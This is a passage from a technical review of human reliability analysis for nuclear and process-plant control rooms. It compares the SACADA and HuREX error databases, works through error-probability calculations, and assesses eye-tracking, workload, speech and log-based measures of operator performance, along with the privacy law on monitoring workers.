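*The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* describes SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), software that the NRC developed under an agreement with the company that runs the South Texas Project nuclear plant. Instructors use it to write a scenario and list what the crew should do about each fault. Each item is a training objective, which may cover one procedure instruction or several steps. For a ruptured steam generator tube with a relief valve stuck open, one list has 14 objectives, from reporting the alarm to stopping the injection of water. Each time a crew attempts an objective, the database gains one opportunity.

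Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute divide the work more finely. Their system, HuREX (Human Reliability data EXtraction), breaks procedure instructions into 22 types of "primitive task". An instruction to start one pump if another has stopped contains four tasks: the supervisor asks about the first pump, an operator checks it, the supervisor orders the second pump started, and the operator starts it. If the operator starts the wrong pump, HuREX records one error in four opportunities. An instructor who treated the whole instruction as a single objective would record one error in one opportunity, so error rates from the two systems are not directly comparable.

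The systems also differ in who marks the errors. Plant staff enter SACADA results after the session, rating performance against the training objectives. In HuREX, specialists review video, control logs, plant readings and the crew's route through the procedures, then cross-check one another's coding. They count an error only when the operator departed from the procedure and the departure led to a wrong equipment operation, a wrong move within the procedures or a wrong message to people outside the control room (Kim, 2020, *Considerations for generating meaningful HRA data*). They do not count it as an error when an operator opens the wrong screen and quickly returns to the right one.

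SACADA instructors describe the conditions for each objective before the crew arrives, usually after a trial run. They might rate workload as normal, with concurrent demands, or with multiple concurrent demands. The description stays the same for every crew unless results across crews show it was wrong, so one crew's failure cannot influence it. HuREX specialists code many conditions from the scenario and the procedure's wording, such as whether an instruction contains an "or". But the first HuREX project also included the supervisor's leadership style, and a specialist who has just watched a crew fail may judge its leader more harshly.

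### Size, access and error rates

| | SACADA | HuREX |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Training at South Texas and a few other plants, in the US and abroad | Training of licensed Korean crews |
| Unit | Training objective | Primitive task |
| Who marks errors | Plant staff | Research specialists |
| Size | About 26,000 results by March 2018 | 10,768 from analogue control rooms and 44,585 from a digital one |
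| Error rate | 0.8 percent overall (209 unsatisfactory results) | From under 0.1 to over 3 percent for different digital task types |

Plants take part in SACADA voluntarily, and the NRC acknowledges that it gets fewer data points when fewer plants take part. The agency expected plants to be reluctant to share sensitive training results, so it designed the software to help instructors with their own work. It has since released part of the database to the public, in five spreadsheets covering results up to March 2019. The spreadsheets give performance statistics and working conditions for each type of mental activity.

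HuREX grows only when specialists analyse more recordings, but they extract far more from each one. The digital collection averages 265 tasks per session.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, used both systems to estimate the probability that a crew fails to carry out feed and bleed after losing all feedwater. They compared three analyses of SACADA data with one of HuREX data:

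| Analysis | Tasks in the failure event | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| SACADA, Azarm and colleagues | 11 | 0.039 |
| SACADA, Nelson and colleagues | 3 | 0.061 |
| SACADA, Chang | 3 | 0.019 |
| HuREX | 20 | 0.039 |

Chang's calculation is the simplest to follow. Crews had failed 2 of 155 comparable monitoring objectives, 4 of 1,169 decisions and 1 of 420 actions. The chance of at least one failure is

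1 − (0.987 × 0.9966 × 0.9976) = 0.019.

These are small counts. With 2 failures in 155, the 95 percent confidence interval for monitoring alone runs from about 0.002 to 0.046.

Nelson and colleagues analysed the same three tasks but used only results from exactly matching conditions. Their error probability for the decision was 0.053, more than 15 times Chang's. Exact matching makes the data more relevant but leaves less of it, because SACADA allows between 60,000 and 3 million combinations of conditions for each type of mental activity. For a combination that no crew has experienced, their formula returns the starting value they had chosen, 0.001. Chang avoided many of these gaps by judging which other conditions were similar enough to include.

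The identical results of 0.039 do not confirm each other. The HuREX analysis concerned a different reactor, where someone outside the control room must supply power to the safety valves before the crew can open them. It also halved its result from 0.078 to 0.039 because a later procedure step might reveal an error.

### EMBRACE: a method built on the counts

The HuREX analysis used EMBRACE, the Korean method whose treatment of linked failures appeared earlier. Like IDHEAS-ECA, EMBRACE separates running out of time from making a mistake. Kim and colleagues calculate the probability of running out of time as

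P(time failure) = 1 − Φ[ln(*T*a ÷ *T*r) ÷ 0.3403].

*T*a is the time available, *T*r is the time a typical crew requires, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant 0.3403 is the spread of crews' times in HuREX, on a logarithmic scale. If the reactor crew typically requires 25 minutes, the probability is 0.042 with 45 minutes available and 0.005 with 60.

These figures are based on time since the loss of feedwater, so the formula treats the 15-minute wait for the cue as if it varied between crews. Counting from the cue instead, with 30 minutes available and 10 required, gives a probability of 0.0006. The choice of starting point changes the result by a factor of about 70, so it matters far more here than the precision of the constant.

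For mistakes, the analyst follows the procedure and adds up the error probabilities of the essential primitive tasks. A shortened path for feed and bleed might look like this:

| Primitive task | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Supervisor enters the step on heat removal | 0.00019 |
| Supervisor asks for the water level | 0.00006 |
| Operator compares the level with the limit | 0.00011 |
| Supervisor moves to the feed-and-bleed procedure | 0.00562 |
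| Supervisor enters the step on starting feed and bleed | 0.00019 |
| Supervisor orders the pumps started | 0.00196 |
| Operator starts the pumps | 0.00184 |
| Supervisor orders the valve opened | 0.00196 |
| Operator opens the valve | 0.00184 |
| Total | 0.0138 |

Moving to the right procedure accounts for two-fifths of the total. The analyst next multiplies by 2.5 for moderate stress, then by 0.5 because a later step tells the crew to check the result:

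0.0138 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.017.

Adding 0.0006 for time gives 0.018. If the analyst had counted time from the loss of feedwater, the total would be 0.059.

The task probabilities come from counted errors and the variation in crew times from measurements, but the other adjustments still rest on judgement. Kim and colleagues obtained the factor weights from 12 experts and combined their answers using Cooke's method. They took the recovery values from THERP's dependence levels, so a procedural check has a failure probability of 0.5, the *d* for high dependence. A single judged weight can greatly change the estimate. If the adverse factor were inattentiveness instead of stress, the multiplier would be 10 and the probability of a mistake would rise from 0.017 to 0.069.

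Deriving probabilities from error counts also involves choices. EMBRACE lists probabilities for 21 task types but has only 11 distinct values. Six kinds of information gathering, from checking an alarm to reading a graph, share the value 0.00011, which suggests that errors were too rare to tell them apart. An earlier analysis of the same reactor's simulator data gave base probabilities two to four times as high for several tasks, including 0.0216 for moving to another step, compared with 0.0056 in EMBRACE.

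*Findings from APR1400 Human Reliability Data Analysis*, the earlier analysis by Kim, Park and Presley, also explains why recovery still depends on judged values. Most recordings lasted between 3 and 40 minutes, and most errors came early in an emergency, when new tasks kept arriving, so researchers saw few recoveries. They had enough data to estimate only how often operators failed to catch their own or a colleague's errors. That probability ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the task. This supports the view that a second person is a weak safeguard, although HuREX leaves out slips that had no effect because operators corrected them in time.

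### Analogue and digital control rooms

Older control rooms have meters, switches and paper procedures, while newer ones put most of these on screens. The APR1400, the Korean reactor in the larger HuREX collection, has a fully digital control room. Its crews took an average of 8.2 minutes from reactor shutdown to the end of the diagnostic procedure, compared with 5.8 minutes in an analogue control room. Kim, Park and Presley attribute the delay to the computer-based procedure, in which operators must click every instruction they complete. Clicking also discourages them from skipping steps and made crews' times more alike, with a standard deviation of 35 percent of the average, compared with 53 percent for analogue crews.

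Operators made 27 errors in 22,792 monitoring tasks, or about 1 in 840, and none was an omission. Kim, Park and Presley consider this an improvement on analogue systems. They also found no errors caused by moving between screens, although earlier researchers had warned of such errors. This is partly because their definition of an error excludes opening a wrong screen if it does not affect the plant. The operators could also reach any display from the main screen in one or two moves, and they knew the system well, whereas many of the earlier experiments had used students.

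Researchers at Halden compared interfaces more directly with what they call micro-tasks. They froze the plant's state and asked operators short questions about the displays, each answerable in less than 20 seconds. In one experiment at a training simulator, operators answered using both tablet screens and conventional panels. This method produces many answers quickly and removes differences in how an accident unfolds. But because operators aren't handling an accident, the results show little about how crews make decisions under pressure.

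Massaiu and Fernandes compared two of these studies and found that the type of task affected the error rate more than the type of interface did. Operators' error rates differed greatly between simple checks and calculations, while digital displays did not significantly increase errors. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* describes this result as preliminary. The HuREX data also show large differences between types of task. On the APR1400, operators were 28 times as likely to make an error when moving to another step as when entering the next one, and six times as likely when continuously adjusting equipment as when operating a simple switch.

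An analyst who has only old THERP values for a modern control room should first check whether the task is the same as the one those values describe. Reading a pressure from a screen may resemble reading it from a meter, but if the screen also calculates the trend, the operator no longer has to work it out, which is the part of the task most likely to go wrong.

### Applying simulator rates to real accidents

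A crew in a simulator expects something to go wrong, so it will probably notice an alarm more readily than a crew on a quiet night shift, and simulator data will underestimate how often crews miss alarms. Other errors may be more common in training. Kim observed that operators were somewhat careless with minor tasks that did not directly affect plant safety. A single correction factor cannot account for both effects. Chang and Franklin include a final step in which analysts adjust simulator results for differences in stress, crew composition and the standard for success, but too few real accidents have occurred to measure how large that adjustment should be.

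Easy tasks present a different problem because crews rarely fail them. When all 14 crews at Halden succeeded at a task, the result was consistent with an error probability of 0.01 or of 0.00001. HuREX analysts can still calculate a value when they have seen no errors, because their statistical method in effect adds half an error to the count:

HEP = (errors + 0.5) ÷ (opportunities + 1).

For 22,792 monitoring tasks with no omissions, this method gives an estimated omission probability of 0.00002 per task. The estimate depends mainly on how many tasks the researchers observed, since twice as many without an omission would halve it.

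Researchers can observe more errors by testing students on simplified simulators, as Yang and Park did. Idaho National Laboratory's SHEEP programme mostly works this way. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) presents such data as a complement to full simulators with licensed crews, not a replacement. Students made screen errors that APR1400 crews did not, which is a good reason to treat student data with caution.

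Both databases also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. SACADA's 26,000 results come from about 2,200 objectives, each attempted by 12 crews on average. The 44,585 digital HuREX tasks come from 168 sessions and 20 scenarios, and a confused crew may make several related errors in one session. If errors in the same session had a correlation of only 0.01, those tasks would provide about as much information as 12,000 independent ones.

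The rarest accidents have the least data. Park and colleagues list only ten APR1400 sessions with feed and bleed after a total loss of feedwater. Even if all ten crews had succeeded, the failure probability could be as high as about 0.26. Analysts get the lower estimates by using error rates from other accidents, which assumes that moving between procedures is equally hard in each. That assumption may be reasonable when the crew recognises the situation, but it is much weaker when a faulty gauge makes feedwater appear to be flowing, and ordinary training seldom includes such cases. Kim, Chang and colleagues say analysts will also need other evidence for large earthquakes and control room fires.

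Rates may not transfer between plants either. In the feed-and-bleed comparison, the American crews' cue was a colour change on a computer display, while the Korean crews reached the same point through a procedure step. Analysts already reuse HuREX numbers for other designs. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Methodological Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, applied the constant 0.3403 to a Framatome-design reactor in Korea. Using IDHEAS-ECA, they estimated a feed-and-bleed failure probability of 0.026, close to the 0.031 from the standard Korean method. But if crews' times varied as much as the analogue diagnosis times did, the constant would be about 0.5, and the probability of needing more than 45 minutes, when a typical crew needs 25, would be 0.12 instead of 0.042.

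### Automatic recording in 2026

Digital control rooms already record much of what HuREX specialists look for. The procedure software logs each completed instruction, and other logs show which screens operators opened and which equipment they operated. A program could use these records to count many of the opportunities for error without anyone watching a video. Software for EMBRACE now matches procedure sentences to primitive tasks and traces the route between steps, so the analyst only has to check which tasks matter.

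Simulator suppliers are also starting to automate crew assessment. In October 2026, GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators, and the AI company Nuclearn announced plans to add Nuclearn's tools to GSE's products. According to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*, instructors will be able to write scenarios in ordinary language and receive automatic performance summaries after each session. These summaries could save plant staff time when they enter results in a system such as SACADA.

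The companies announced these as training tools. To produce an error rate, the software would also have to record the tasks done correctly and apply the same definition of error after every update. It would also have to record what the crew says. If a supervisor orders the wrong valve opened and the operator questions the order, the control log will show only that the operator opened the right valve.

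## Measuring operator behaviour to predict error

A control log also does not show whether an operator first misread a gauge or acted correctly while confused. Researchers measure response times, eye movements, heart rate and speech to detect these problems. Some hope to use such measurements to prevent errors instead of only estimating how often they occur. *Towards predicting human error*, for example, presents eye tracking as an alternative to error probabilities, which it criticises for emphasising that error is inevitable.

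A measure of operator behaviour may vary with workload, differ between operators who performed well and those who performed badly, or predict an error early enough for someone to prevent it. A measure that varies with workload does not necessarily predict errors, because a busy operator may make none. A difference between good and poor performers may appear only once the poor performers are already failing.

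### Response times and control actions

Response time has the clearest link to failure, and IDHEAS-ECA and EMBRACE already use it. The measured time depends on when timing starts and which action ends it.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, extracted several time measures from the logs of a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the simplest scenario, the automatic pressure control on a tank failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. Reaction time ended when the participant switched the valve to manual, response time when they last adjusted it, and recovery time when the low-pressure alarm cleared. All three started at the fault rather than the alarm, so they included time in which the participant had no signal to respond to.

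In one study, 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, worked in four groups with different kinds of support. One group had an AI system that detected faults early and suggested what to do. In the two easier scenarios, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group with the same displays but no AI, but its error rate was not significantly different. Some of the gain in speed may have come from the earlier warning. An operator can also act quickly and still make an error, such as closing the wrong valve.

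In the hardest scenario, unlike in the others, a longer "response time" was better because it measured how long participants held off a rise in reactor temperature. A model that combined the scenarios without allowing for this would produce a meaningless average.

Logs also record how often operators take control actions such as acknowledging alarms, silencing alarms and opening displays. Amazu and colleagues suggest that acknowledging many alarms, or opening many displays when one would do, can be a sign of poor awareness. Their own results do not support using these counts as a simple rule. In the hardest scenario, participants whose alarm system filtered out unimportant alarms acknowledged more alarms than those without the filter, yet failed less often. The number of displays opened did not differ significantly between the groups they compared in any scenario.

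A raw count also depends on what happens in the plant. An operator who acknowledges 30 alarms may be overwhelmed or may be handling them efficiently. Dividing the count by the number of alarms that sounded helps, but some activity leaves no record. Amazu and colleagues could count how often participants opened a procedure only in the two groups that had procedures on screen, because the log did not record when paper procedures were opened.

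### Fixations, transitions and entropy

An eye tracker records many times a second where a person is looking. Software groups these points into fixations, which are pauses of roughly a tenth of a second or more on one place. Researchers then calculate dwell time, the total time spent looking at a display, and count transitions from one display to another.

Gaze entropy summarises how widely attention is spread. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of fixations on each display, then

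*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

If an operator looks equally often at four displays, the entropy of their looks is −4 × 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits, the highest possible value for four displays. If the displays get 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent of the looks, the entropy is about 0.85 bits. If the operator looks at only one display, it is 0.

This formula ignores the order in which the operator looks at the displays. Transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next display from the present one:

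*H*T = −Σ *p*ᵢ Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log₂ *p*ᵢⱼ,

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from display *i* to display *j*. Suppose one operator always checks the four displays in the same order, while another chooses at random among the other three each time. Both spread their attention evenly and have an ordinary entropy of 2 bits. The transition entropy is 0 for the first operator and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for the second.

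Researchers usually expect high entropy to accompany poor understanding, because an operator who knows what is wrong can concentrate on a few relevant readings. But entropy can also be low when an operator is dangerously wrong. A reactor crew that watches one faulty gauge for 85 percent of the time, convinced that feedwater is flowing, has the same entropy, 0.85 bits, as a crew that watches the right gauge for the same share of the time. Entropy does not measure whether a display is relevant or its reading is true.

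The task and the equipment also affect gaze:

- Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, found that entropy fell when one of several simultaneous tasks needed more continuous monitoring.
- In *Comparing Two Control Room Intervention Procedure Formats*, people using paper procedures made fewer fixations than people using procedures on a screen.
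- Iqbal, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2018), in *Towards Obviating Human Errors in Real-time through Eye Tracking*, used gaze entropy to follow changes in workload as people learned a task.

A plant that sets a limit for "normal" gaze would therefore have to reset it after changing its screens, and perhaps for each trainee.

### What gaze showed during a disturbance

Researchers in India ran the main series of process-industry experiments on a simulated ethanol plant. In *Eye gaze movement studies of control room operators*, Sharma, Bhavsar and colleagues (2016) tested 72 participants, whom they call student "operators", and found gaze patterns associated with poor control of the plant.

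*Performance Monitoring of Control Room Operators through Eye Gaze Analysis* (Bhavsar, Srinivasan and Srinivasan, 2015) describes an experiment in which students with a background in control theory each did ten tasks. The students could see 11 measured variables, a list of alarms and a graph of one variable of their choice, and they corrected disturbances by moving valves. They succeeded in 91 percent of the tasks. Those who failed paid less attention to the variables that the disturbance directly affected. However, nearly 12 percent of the successful students had gaze patterns much like those of students who failed.

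Bhavsar and colleagues suggest that these people succeeded with a weaker understanding of the plant and might benefit from more training. This is plausible, but the gaze pattern could also be a poor indicator of understanding. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test later whether the same people fail more often on new tasks.

*Quantifying situation awareness of control room operators using eye-gaze behavior* (2017) proposed entropy as a measure of situation awareness, meaning an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. According to *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues, 2022), successful participants made significantly fewer gaze transitions and had less scattered fixations than unsuccessful ones while correcting a disturbance. In normal running, the two groups' gaze behaviour was much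 the same.

A shift manager therefore could not use such measurements from a quiet shift to identify who would fail in an emergency. Even during the disturbance, scattered gaze may be a result of failure as well as a warning of it, since an operator whose first correction has not worked will look around for another explanation. These experiments support using the measurements to distinguish good from poor performance afterwards, but do not establish how early a supervisor could have told the two apart.

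Working operators may also look around widely for good reasons. Afzal and colleagues studied Australian electricity-market operators, who each had seven screens, during training and real shifts. In unexpected events, the operators looked back and forth more between distant applications, partly because they had arranged their screens for normal running. They also had to find the right procedure among hundreds of Word documents.

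### Recent gaze studies in nuclear simulators

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity*, had 21 nuclear engineering graduate students carry out 17 tasks from emergency procedures on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. A statistical model based on 25 gaze features accounted for 54 percent of the variation in the tasks' complexity scores, which the researchers had calculated beforehand from the written steps. They tested the model on tasks it had not been fitted to, but 17 tasks are few for a model with 25 features. The study supports a link between gaze and task demands, though it did not test whether gaze predicts errors.

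Lee and Jung (2025), in *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time*, asked 16 engineering undergraduates questions about a prototype display for nuclear accidents. Over 240 trials, gaze entropy, a measure of how scattered a person's gaze is, had a correlation of 0.595 with the time taken to answer, and so accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in time. But Lee and Jung calculated entropy from all the eye movements between the question and the answer. A person who takes longer has time to look at more of the screen, which could produce a correlation even if scattered attention does not slow anyone down. Measuring entropy over only the first few seconds of each trial would better test whether it predicts response time.

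Kim and Kim (2026), in *Developing Eye Movement-based Situation Awareness Measurement in Multi-Module Operation*, studied people supervising one or two small reactors. The participants had taken nuclear courses or had relevant programme experience, and they followed a procedure to diagnose simulated accidents. From 46 recordings, Kim and Kim derived the equation

*A*′ = 1.087 − 0.427 × *H*micro − 0.374 × *H*macro.

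*A*′ is a situation awareness score from a questionnaire. *H*micro is the average transition entropy within each reactor's displays, and *H*macro measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how unpredictably the person switches between reactors. With only one reactor, *H*macro is 0, so raising *H*micro from 0.5 to 1 bit lowers the predicted *A*′ from 0.87 to 0.66.

The two entropies together account for 28 percent of the variation in scores. *H*micro correlated with the score whether people supervised one reactor (−0.42) or two (−0.49). The evidence for *H*macro is much weaker. Among the 21 recordings with two reactors, its correlation with the score was only −0.09, so its effect in the equation may mostly reflect that two reactors are harder to follow than one. Kim and Kim propose using the same equation for three or more reactors, but they did not test this. None of these three studies used licensed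 reactor crews.

### Workload ratings and physiology

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask. In the widely used NASA Task Load Index, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100. They then choose the more important factor in each of the 15 possible pairs, and the number of times they choose a factor becomes its weight. The workload score is

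sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15.

If an operator rates time pressure at 90 and gives it a weight of 4, time pressure adds 24 points to the total score. A high score suggests that the operator has little spare attention for an unexpected alarm. However, operators usually give the ratings after the task, when they know how it went, and an operator who never noticed an alarm may remember an easy shift.

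Physiological measures do not rely on the operator's memory. Heart rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats changes, and it tends to fall as mental load rises. One common measure of it is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. For intervals of 800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 20, −30 and 20, so the measure is about 24 milliseconds. A real measurement needs minutes of data, and talking, walking or drinking coffee can also change heart rate variability. Pupils also widen with mental effort, but they respond strongly to screen brightness.

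Afzal and colleagues found that workload was higher during unexpected events than in normal operation. This supports using heart measurements to follow workload, and the evidence is valuable because the participants were working operators. The result does not show how likely a busy operator is to make a mistake. The paper also cites a review of 91 studies that identified 78 physiological measures. About 72 percent of the studies found promising results, but researchers had yet to show that the measures worked across different experiments.

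Other researchers combine several sources of data. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, collected smartwatch data, eye movements, process logs and questionnaires from 47 people at a simulated chemical plant. They propose an AI system that would step in when it detects a high workload or predicts that the operator will probably fail. Combining measures can help when each is affected by a different kind of interference. If they all respond mainly to task difficulty, the combination will still reveal more about the task than about the operator.

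### Freezing the simulator to ask questions

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher stops the simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator what they saw, what it meant and what the plant would do next. The score is the proportion of correct answers. It is more directly linked to error than heart rate is, because an operator who does not know that the water level is falling is unlikely to start feed and bleed.

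Freezing a simulator to question operators partly tests their memory, and an experienced operator may not memorise a pressure that is always on the screen. The interruption can also change what happens next, because a question about water level may prompt the operator to check it as soon as the simulator restarts. The technique is also limited to simulators, because nobody can freeze a working plant.

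Kim and Kim used a questionnaire designed for control rooms, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory. It asks about the past, present and future trends of plant readings. If *H* is the proportion of real changes that the operator reports and *F* is the proportion of stable readings that the operator wrongly reports as changing, the score is

*A*′ = 0.5 + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) ÷ [4*H*(1 − *F*)],

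provided *H* is at least as large as *F*. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect answers give 1. The formula prevents an operator from scoring well by reporting changes everywhere.

The score is coarse because there are only nine questions per reactor. If five readings changed and four did not, an operator who reports four of the changes and one false change scores 0.86, and reporting the fifth change too would raise the score to 0.94. Kim and Kim also asked the questions only after the participant had diagnosed the accident, so their results connect gaze with awareness at the end of the diagnosis, not with a later error.

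### Speech and teamwork

Reactor crews commonly use three-way communication, in which one person gives an order, another repeats it and the first confirms. A researcher can count the proportion of orders that crew members repeat correctly. If nobody repeats an order, the crew loses one chance to catch an error, although the operator may still carry out the order correctly.

The total amount of talk is harder to interpret. In the Australian control rooms, communication increased greatly during unexpected events, as operators discussed decisions and explained what they were doing. A program that treated frequent speech as a sign of trouble would detect the event itself and might give a worse score to a crew that coordinated well.

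Amazu and colleagues describe work at Halden in which a computer classified workload from speech, alarms and interface activity. Its accuracy was 61 percent with data from the whole crew and averaged 72 percent when the researchers trained it for a single operator. The number of alarms was one of the most useful inputs, so the computer was partly measuring how serious the plant's problems were.

Observers can instead rate qualities such as leadership and coordination. To check whether two observers agree, researchers often calculate

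κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two observers agree on 80 percent of items and would agree on 60 percent by chance, κ is 0.5. Even a high κ doesn't show that the ratings predict error. Knowing the outcome may sway both observers, as it could when HuREX specialists coded leadership style. Asking observers to rate a recording that stops before the outcome would avoid this bias.

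### Muting alarms the operator has already noticed

An alarm is a nuisance if the operator already expects it. In *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) tried to detect that expectation from the operator's gaze. Their system muted an alarm if the operator had looked at the reading at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm. The reading also had to be close to its limit, fluctuating strongly or on course to cross the limit, depending on the version. A muted alarm appeared as a yellow outline without a sound.

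The participants were 24 engineering students with little or no industrial experience. They watched recordings of a simulated plant and clicked on the reading they thought would trigger an alarm, while keeping the level in a feedwater tank between 20 and 60 percent. They preferred the gaze-based versions to ordinary alarms, but did not control the tank significantly better with them. The type of alarm accounted for about 6 percent of the relevant variation in performance.

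The odds of predicting an alarm correctly were 3.9 times as high when the system detected the required gaze pattern (95 percent confidence interval 2.25 to 6.68). Gaze therefore gave some indication of what people expected a few seconds later. But participants often failed to predict alarms that the system then muted. Fluctuating readings attracted the most gaze without making prediction easier, which suggests that people sometimes looked because they were unsure. Herdt and colleagues also report the number of muted trials inconsistently, giving 65 of 432 in one place and analysing 125 in another.

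Muting could silence the alarm for the filling tank when the process operator still needs it. If the operator looked twice at the rising level while comparing it with another tank, then turned to a different job, the system would count the two glances as awareness and mute the alarm. The HEART estimate of 0.033 for missing the alarm was based on a normal sound and display, so an analyst could not use it for a muted alarm. Herdt and colleagues did not measure how often operators would fail to act on a muted alarm, and a plant would need that rate before using the system for any alarm that protects against an accident.

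### Recording cognitive errors at Kozloduy

The Kozloduy nuclear plant in Bulgaria plans to collect information about operators' thinking during regular training. *Symptom Identification, Modeling, and Context Observation Data Mining System* (Petkov, 2026) describes the method, which uses the plant's full-scope simulator and licensed crews. The simulator already archives plant readings and signals. Software will select the ones that cross a limit in the emergency procedures and order these "symptoms" by time.

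For each period, the system compares the symptoms that have appeared with those that the operator has recognised. A growing gap suggests that the operator's picture of the plant is falling behind. Petkov uses the comparison to estimate the probabilities of errors in thinking and in carrying out an action, then combines them:

HEP = (1 − *C*) × *E* × *R*E + *C* × (1 − *R*C) × *E* × *R*E + *C* × *R*C.

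Here *C* is the probability of a thinking error, *E* is the probability of an execution error, and *R*C and *R*E are the probabilities of failing to correct each one. This version assumes that *E* and *R*E stay the same after the operator corrects a thinking error, which Petkov's full equation does not. With illustrative values of 0.05 for *C*, 0.01 for *E* and 0.5 for both *R*C and *R*E, the total is 0.03, of which 0.025 comes from uncorrected thinking errors.

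It is hard to tell when an operator recognised something. The first version will rely mainly on the simulator's existing records, with eye tracking and voice recognition as possible additions. Without them, an operator who notices a falling water level but says and does nothing for a minute may look the same as one who has not noticed it. An eye tracker would help only partly, since an operator can look at a reading without understanding it. Petkov presents no results yet. The first useful test would be whether crews with higher calculated probabilities fail more often.

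### From a measure to a warning, and to an HEP

A measure that distinguishes failures from successes in a laboratory can still give mostly false warnings in a plant, because trained operators fail much less often than students. Suppose a gaze pattern appears before every failure and in 12 percent of successful tasks, close to the figure that Bhavsar and colleagues found for successful operators who resembled unsuccessful ones. In 10,000 tasks, the results would be:

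| Probability of failure | Failures | False warnings | Share of warnings followed by failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (student tasks) | 900 | 1,092 | 45% |
| 0.033 (tank alarm) | 330 | 1,160 | 22% |
| 0.001 (a very reliable task) | 10 | 1,199 | 0.8% |

This calculation is optimistic, since no real measure would detect every failure. A warning that is right 22 percent of the time could still be useful if it only prompts a colleague to check the tank level. If it instead handed control to an automatic system, more than three-quarters of the interventions would interrupt an operator who was about to succeed.

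The warning must also come early enough. If the tank operator has 13 minutes to act, a measure that needs two minutes of data leaves 11, but one calculated over the whole response is available only after the response is over. Errors are easiest to predict when the software can determine exactly which step is due. In laboratory computer tasks, researchers have used eye movements to predict when people would forget a final step, and have prompted them before they did. At the tank, a similar system might detect that the operator has closed the valve and is about to leave the display without checking the flow. A misdiagnosis in a reactor control room is harder to predict because it doesn't happen at a single identifiable moment.

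None of the control room studies described here tested whether a warning prevented errors by trained operators. Most support a link between measures of operator behaviour and workload or task demand, or a difference in performance that researchers found afterwards.

To estimate error probability from a measure, researchers would have to define the failure and its time limit, then record the measure before each success as well as each failure. They would also need enough failures, and at a failure probability of 0.033, recording 50 would take about 1,500 tank alarms. They could then estimate the probability of failure at each level of the measure and check the estimates on operators whose data they had not used. If the data came from students or a simulator, they would have to adjust the estimates for the plant's lower or higher failure rate. Fitting models to interface logs requires the same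 definitions and counts.

Even a successful conversion might not change the error probability in a risk model. In the tank example, the gaze pattern appears on about 15 percent of occasions, and the operator fails on 22 percent of those. The product is 0.033, the original average. The measure identifies the more dangerous occasions, but a PRA usually uses the average over all occasions. That average changes only if the measurements show that the original estimate was wrong, or if someone uses the warnings to prevent failures.

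An analyst could also use a measure to support the rating of a performance shaping factor. For example, heart rate might justify rating stress as high in SPAR-H. The multiplier of 2 would still come from the worksheet, because heart rate does not show how much stress increases error.

### Monitoring operators at work

*Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption* reports a study in which working power controllers spent two 20-minute periods of a normal shift wearing eye-tracking glasses and a sensor that measures blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The controllers gave informed consent, and the researchers matched the data by code instead of by name. Volunteers can leave an experiment like this, but operators may fear losing their jobs if they refuse to let an employer record every shift under their own names.

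Data protection regulators in the European Union generally doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring by their employer, so the employer usually needs another legal ground. It must also collect only the data that is necessary, and it will often have to assess the effect on workers' privacy beforehand. Heart data can count as health data, which has stricter protection.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion, so a system that detects a sleepy operator may be lawful. It is less clear whether mental workload counts as an emotion. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interpreted the safety exception narrowly and excluded general monitoring of stress from it. The Act also classes AI systems that monitor and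 evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so employers who use them must inform workers and their representatives.

The United States has no general federal law on biometric monitoring at work. Illinois requires private companies to obtain written consent before collecting scans of the iris, retina or face geometry, but a device that records only the direction of gaze may fall outside that law. American reactor operators already accept more scrutiny than most workers. NRC rules require random drug and alcohol tests, limit working hours and require staff to watch colleagues for signs of impairment.

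Monitoring can also change the behaviour it measures. Amazu and colleagues chose logs partly because operators may find eye trackers and brain sensors too intrusive for daily use. Operators don't have to wear anything for logging, but they may still work differently if they expect a manager to review each click. An operator whose appraisal depends on gaze entropy can learn to look at the approved displays in the approved order without thinking about the readings. An operator who knows that two glances will mute an alarm can glance twice just to silence it. A plant could reduce these incentives by keeping the data out of appraisals and discipline, but it would have to convince operators that the rule would still hold after a serious accident.

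## Fitting statistical models to plant logs and event reports

Plants keep alarm journals and control logs on every shift, so an analyst can study thousands of alarms. According to Amazu and colleagues, process plants store records of operators' manual interventions but rarely analyse them, and one gas producer had recorded its data in a way that made measures of behaviour hard to extract. To estimate an error probability from such records, the analyst has to turn them into a list of opportunities for error, each with an outcome and the conditions that came before it.

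### From log entries to opportunities

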